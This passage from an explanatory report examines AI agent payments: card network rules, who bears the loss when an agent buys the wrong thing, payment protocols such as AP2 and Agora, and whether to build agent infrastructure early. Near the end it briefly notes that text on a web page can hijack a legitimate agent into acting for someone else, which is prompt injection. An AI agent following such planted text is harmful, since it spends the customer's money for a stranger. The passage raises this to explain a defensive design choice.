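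Of the four, only Visa covers agents in its general rulebook. Under the edition of 24 October 2026, a registered agent may buy only within criteria the cardholder has set, and an order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a company that breaks the rules. Visa's rules are the closest equivalent agents have to SWIFT's membership rules, because an agent that loses its registration also loses its access to tokens.

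Mastercard governs agents through its products, which it says include tokens that tie an agent to an individual user. The law firm FBT Gibbons concludes that resolving a dispute over an agent's Mastercard purchase still depends on inference from rules Mastercard wrote for other situations.

### Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing

When an American cardholder reports an unauthorised payment, the bank that issued the card usually refunds it. The bank can then recover the money from the shop through the card network, a process called a chargeback. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), the shop can prevent this by proving that the customer authorised the payment. A shop that dealt only with an agent has no record of a person clicking "buy".

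| What went wrong | Who bears the loss by default |
|---|---|
| A thief paid through a card network's agent scheme | the bank that issued the card |
| A thief paid with card details entered at an ordinary checkout | the shop |
| The agent bought something the customer did not want | the customer, unless the bank accepts a complaint; then the shop, unless it shows that the order matched the instructions |
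| The agent broke a limit the customer had set | unsettled |
| The agent paid in a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks a currency | the customer, because no chargeback exists |

The fraud cases follow existing rules, and Worldpay, which processes payments for shops, considers them reasonably well handled. Purchases that involve no fraud are harder. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the budget, and every seller delivers.

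Visa's rule makes the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. But Visa set no separate procedure for disputes about agents, so a customer can still complain that the goods were not as described, and the shop has to answer. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute. Debit card holders have weaker grounds because American law protects them against transfers by someone without authority, and a customer who gave an agent the card has probably given it authority. FBT Gibbons thinks a customer may have no claim if, for example, an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price.

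No card rule makes the AI company pay for its agent's mistakes. Under OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet, its payment service for agents, the company neither decides nor funds refunds unless the law requires it. At the conference that PYMNTS covered, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The AI company can often prevent a misreading most easily, since neither the shop nor the bank sees the customer's conversation with the agent. But a request for "a nice hotel" is vague, and a provider that compensated every disappointed customer would have to charge all its customers more.

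American Express has promised to cover some of these losses. Its page *The next generation of commerce* describes the cover as a future service. The agent must be registered and must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated instructions, and the customer must first try to return the purchase. A claim may fail if the instructions used words like "best" or "really nice". In November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* named American Express as the only card company offering such protection.

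Those excluded words would limit what a liability shift could cover. The chip-card rule worked because both sides could establish whether the shop's terminal read chips. A rule for agents could make the AI company pay if it cannot produce a signed mandate, and the shop pay if it accepted an order that broke a limit in the mandate. Software could apply such a rule to prices, dates and quantities, but not to whether 40 minutes is too far from the beach. Worldpay reports that EMVCo, which maintains the chip-card specifications, has a task force on agent payments, and that no liability shift exists yet.

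Wagman expects the companies that write the protocols to avoid the question of who bears losses, because each would prefer that someone else did. The present rules support that view, since losses fall mostly on shops and customers. Large shops can pass the risk to the agent's provider by contract, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), but small shops rarely have the bargaining power. Courts could still change this. Blycha and colleagues point to California's lawsuit of November 2026 over OpenAI's safeguards, though it concerns cyberattacks, not shopping.

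Shops have a reason to ask for evidence. Visa monitors an American shop if its fraud reports and disputes total at least 1,500 a month and reach 1.5 per cent of its online sales. Chargeflow gives hypothetical rates of 0.6 per cent for ordinary orders and 6 per cent for agents' orders. At those rates, a shop would reach 1.5 per cent once agents placed one order in six. It could then demand signed mandates or block agents, which costs less.

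### How much agents buy

Most activity in AI agent payments is still testing. In April 2026 Luke Gebb of American Express told Fortune (2026) that there had probably been as many press releases about purchases by agents as actual purchases. A month earlier, according to The Paypers, Mastercard and the bank Santander had completed what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework. Visa runs a programme in which banks test such payments with live cards and real shops.

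The largest recent step is ChatGPT Wallet, which opened on 13 November. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion a week, but only American subscribers to the expensive Pro plan can use the wallet at first. They must approve every purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. Their approval avoids most of the liability problem, because the customer has seen the shop, the items and the total. Wagman calls an agent that needs approval for every purchase just a faster checkout button, and expects the approval step to be dropped.

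Figures for AI traffic are much larger. Visa said in October 2025 that AI-driven visits to American retail sites had risen 4,700 per cent in a year, but most of those visits were probably to compare prices for people who then bought things themselves. With so few purchases, the rules on losses have had little chance to move anyone to common standards. Few systems depend on those rules yet, so the networks could still change them with little disruption.

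### Can language models do without fixed formats?

Some researchers think that agents do not need most of these standards. Finance needed fixed formats because its software could not read anything else. A language model can read a loose description, ask for missing information, and write a converter when a partner changes a field name. These researchers think standards bodies would waste years on formats that two agents could quickly work out themselves.

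The most developed version is Agora, from *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024). Two Agora agents start by communicating in ordinary language. If they keep exchanging the same kind of request, one writes a short document describing a format for it, and the other accepts it. From then on, they identify the document by its hash, and each processes the messages with a small model-written program. They use a model again only when something unusual happens.

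The test used a simulated network of 100 agents, some acting for users and others offering services. Handling 1,000 requests cost about $8 in model fees, against about $36 when the agents used only ordinary language. The saving came from replacing conversation with fixed formats, so the result supports using such formats and challenges only the idea that a committee has to write them.

A later benchmark, *Which LLM Multi-Agent Protocol to Choose?* (Du et al., 2025), compared the speed and reliability of Agora, A2A, ACP and ANP on the same tasks. Depending on the protocol, the time needed to clear a queue of requests varied by up to 36.5 per cent and the average delay by about three and a half seconds. Those differences matter to engineers, but they do not show whether agents from two companies with opposing interests would agree on a format and interpret it the same way.

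Addresses in payment messages are a harder test. More than half of the payments on Swift in July 2026 had an unstructured address for the payer. A language model could split "9 CUBA STREET, LEEDS GB" into fields correctly nearly every time, and would do much of the work banks were paying consultants for. Neither the model nor Swift could supply a country that nobody had recorded. The model could guess, but if 60 per cent of Swift's 4.5 million daily instructions needed a guess and one guess in a thousand was wrong, about 2,700 payments a day would list the wrong country.

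Agents have an advantage over a bank's old software because they can ask for clarification. Yuan and colleagues describe a human travel agent who, when told to book a flight to Springfield, asks whether the customer means Illinois or Massachusetts. Current protocols leave such questions to the prompts and wrapper code that developers write, which hides the work of maintaining them. An agent could send the question back up the chain to Marlow, but only if it has a route back and somebody there knows the answer. A bank in the middle of the chain also needs an answer it can rely on if a regulator asks, and an agent's fluent guess looks the same as a reliable answer.

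AP2 has also moved in this direction. In its first version, the customer signed the agent's plain-language interpretation of what the customer wanted, together with details such as product categories, and the shop could decide whether that was clear enough. Version 0.2 relies instead on limits that ordinary code can test. A model still turns Hale's request into a draft, but the parties who release the goods and the money no longer have to interpret a sentence.

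### Building early or waiting

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues for building shared systems around agents before agents become widespread. These systems would trace an agent's actions to a person or company, shape how agents deal with each other, and detect and undo harm. Examples include agent identifiers, certificates of what an agent can do, channels for reporting incidents, and ways to reverse an agent's actions.

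The best argument for starting early comes from finance. SWIFT carried payments for 41 years before it required a single reference for each one, although adding it was a fairly small job. American regulators approved the Consolidated Audit Trail only after the 2010 crash, and it took 14 years to go from the first proposal to full operation. Identifiers and delegation records are also small compared with the messages they accompany, so mistakes in them are easier to fix.

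Dey and Viradecha object that Chan and colleagues set out what the infrastructure should do without specifying the services that would do it. A more serious worry is who would control it. In AP2's first version, trust was to begin with lists of approved agents that each company drew up by hand. Google's agent would be on every list, but a start-up's would not. A large platform could also use a registry meant to help investigators find Weser to exclude it.

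Others would rather wait, because designers of agent protocols have learned things from use that they could not have learned in a committee. MCP's maintainers removed message batching after less than three months and removed sessions in July 2026. If a 2025 law had required companies to use that spring's version, they would now have to keep both features. FIPA's agent language of the 1990s had precise definitions, but they depended on agents' beliefs, which nobody could check. OpenAI dropped its first version of checkout within months.

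The economist Paul David described this trade-off in 1987. Authorities can easily influence a standard only for a short time near the start, when they know least about which design is good. He compared them to blind giants. He called users left with a standard that everybody else has abandoned "angry orphans".

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they tend to have different parts of a protocol in mind. Signing documents with a private key is a decades-old method and companies understand how it fails, but nobody has comparable experience with how agents should negotiate. AP2 also shows how a standard can define a format precisely and still allow changes. Each mandate includes its exact version, such as `mandate.payment.1`, and an incompatible change gets a new number. However, a shop that supports only version 1 will refuse version 2, so someone still has to manage the transition.

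### Where finance is a poor guide

Software changes faster now. In the ten-bank example, switching cost each bank 5 and made sense only if six partners used the new format. If a coding agent cut that cost to 1, two partners would be enough. This may be why A2A's users could accept two incompatible versions within a year. But writing code was only part of what delayed banks, and an agent that writes converters does not shorten waits for other organizations. Some companies moving to SEPA direct debits had to get the details of their customers' mandates from the customers' banks, and many had to wait until their own banks were ready for testing.

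Agents also have no single network. SWIFT's members jointly owned the network they used, whereas the companies behind agent protocols compete to sell agents, cloud services and payment services. These companies may still cooperate, as their donation of MCP and A2A to a foundation suggests, but each can also extend a shared protocol in ways that work best with its own products.

The greatest difference from bank messaging is that the sender may be hostile. SWIFT admitted banks that supervisors had licensed, and a bank that sent misleading messages risked penalties such as the one Lloyds TSB accepted, whereas anybody can start an agent. Text on a web page can also make a legitimate agent act for somebody else, which is one reason AP2 keeps the customer's signature away from the language model.

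Accepting old and new formats side by side is more dangerous for agent orders than it was for payment messages. When Swift accepted both MT and ISO 20022, a bank still using the old format was only behind schedule. If a shop accepts both signed and unsigned orders from agents, a thief will send unsigned ones. Card networks had the same problem while shops still accepted the magnetic stripe, and they responded with the liability shift.
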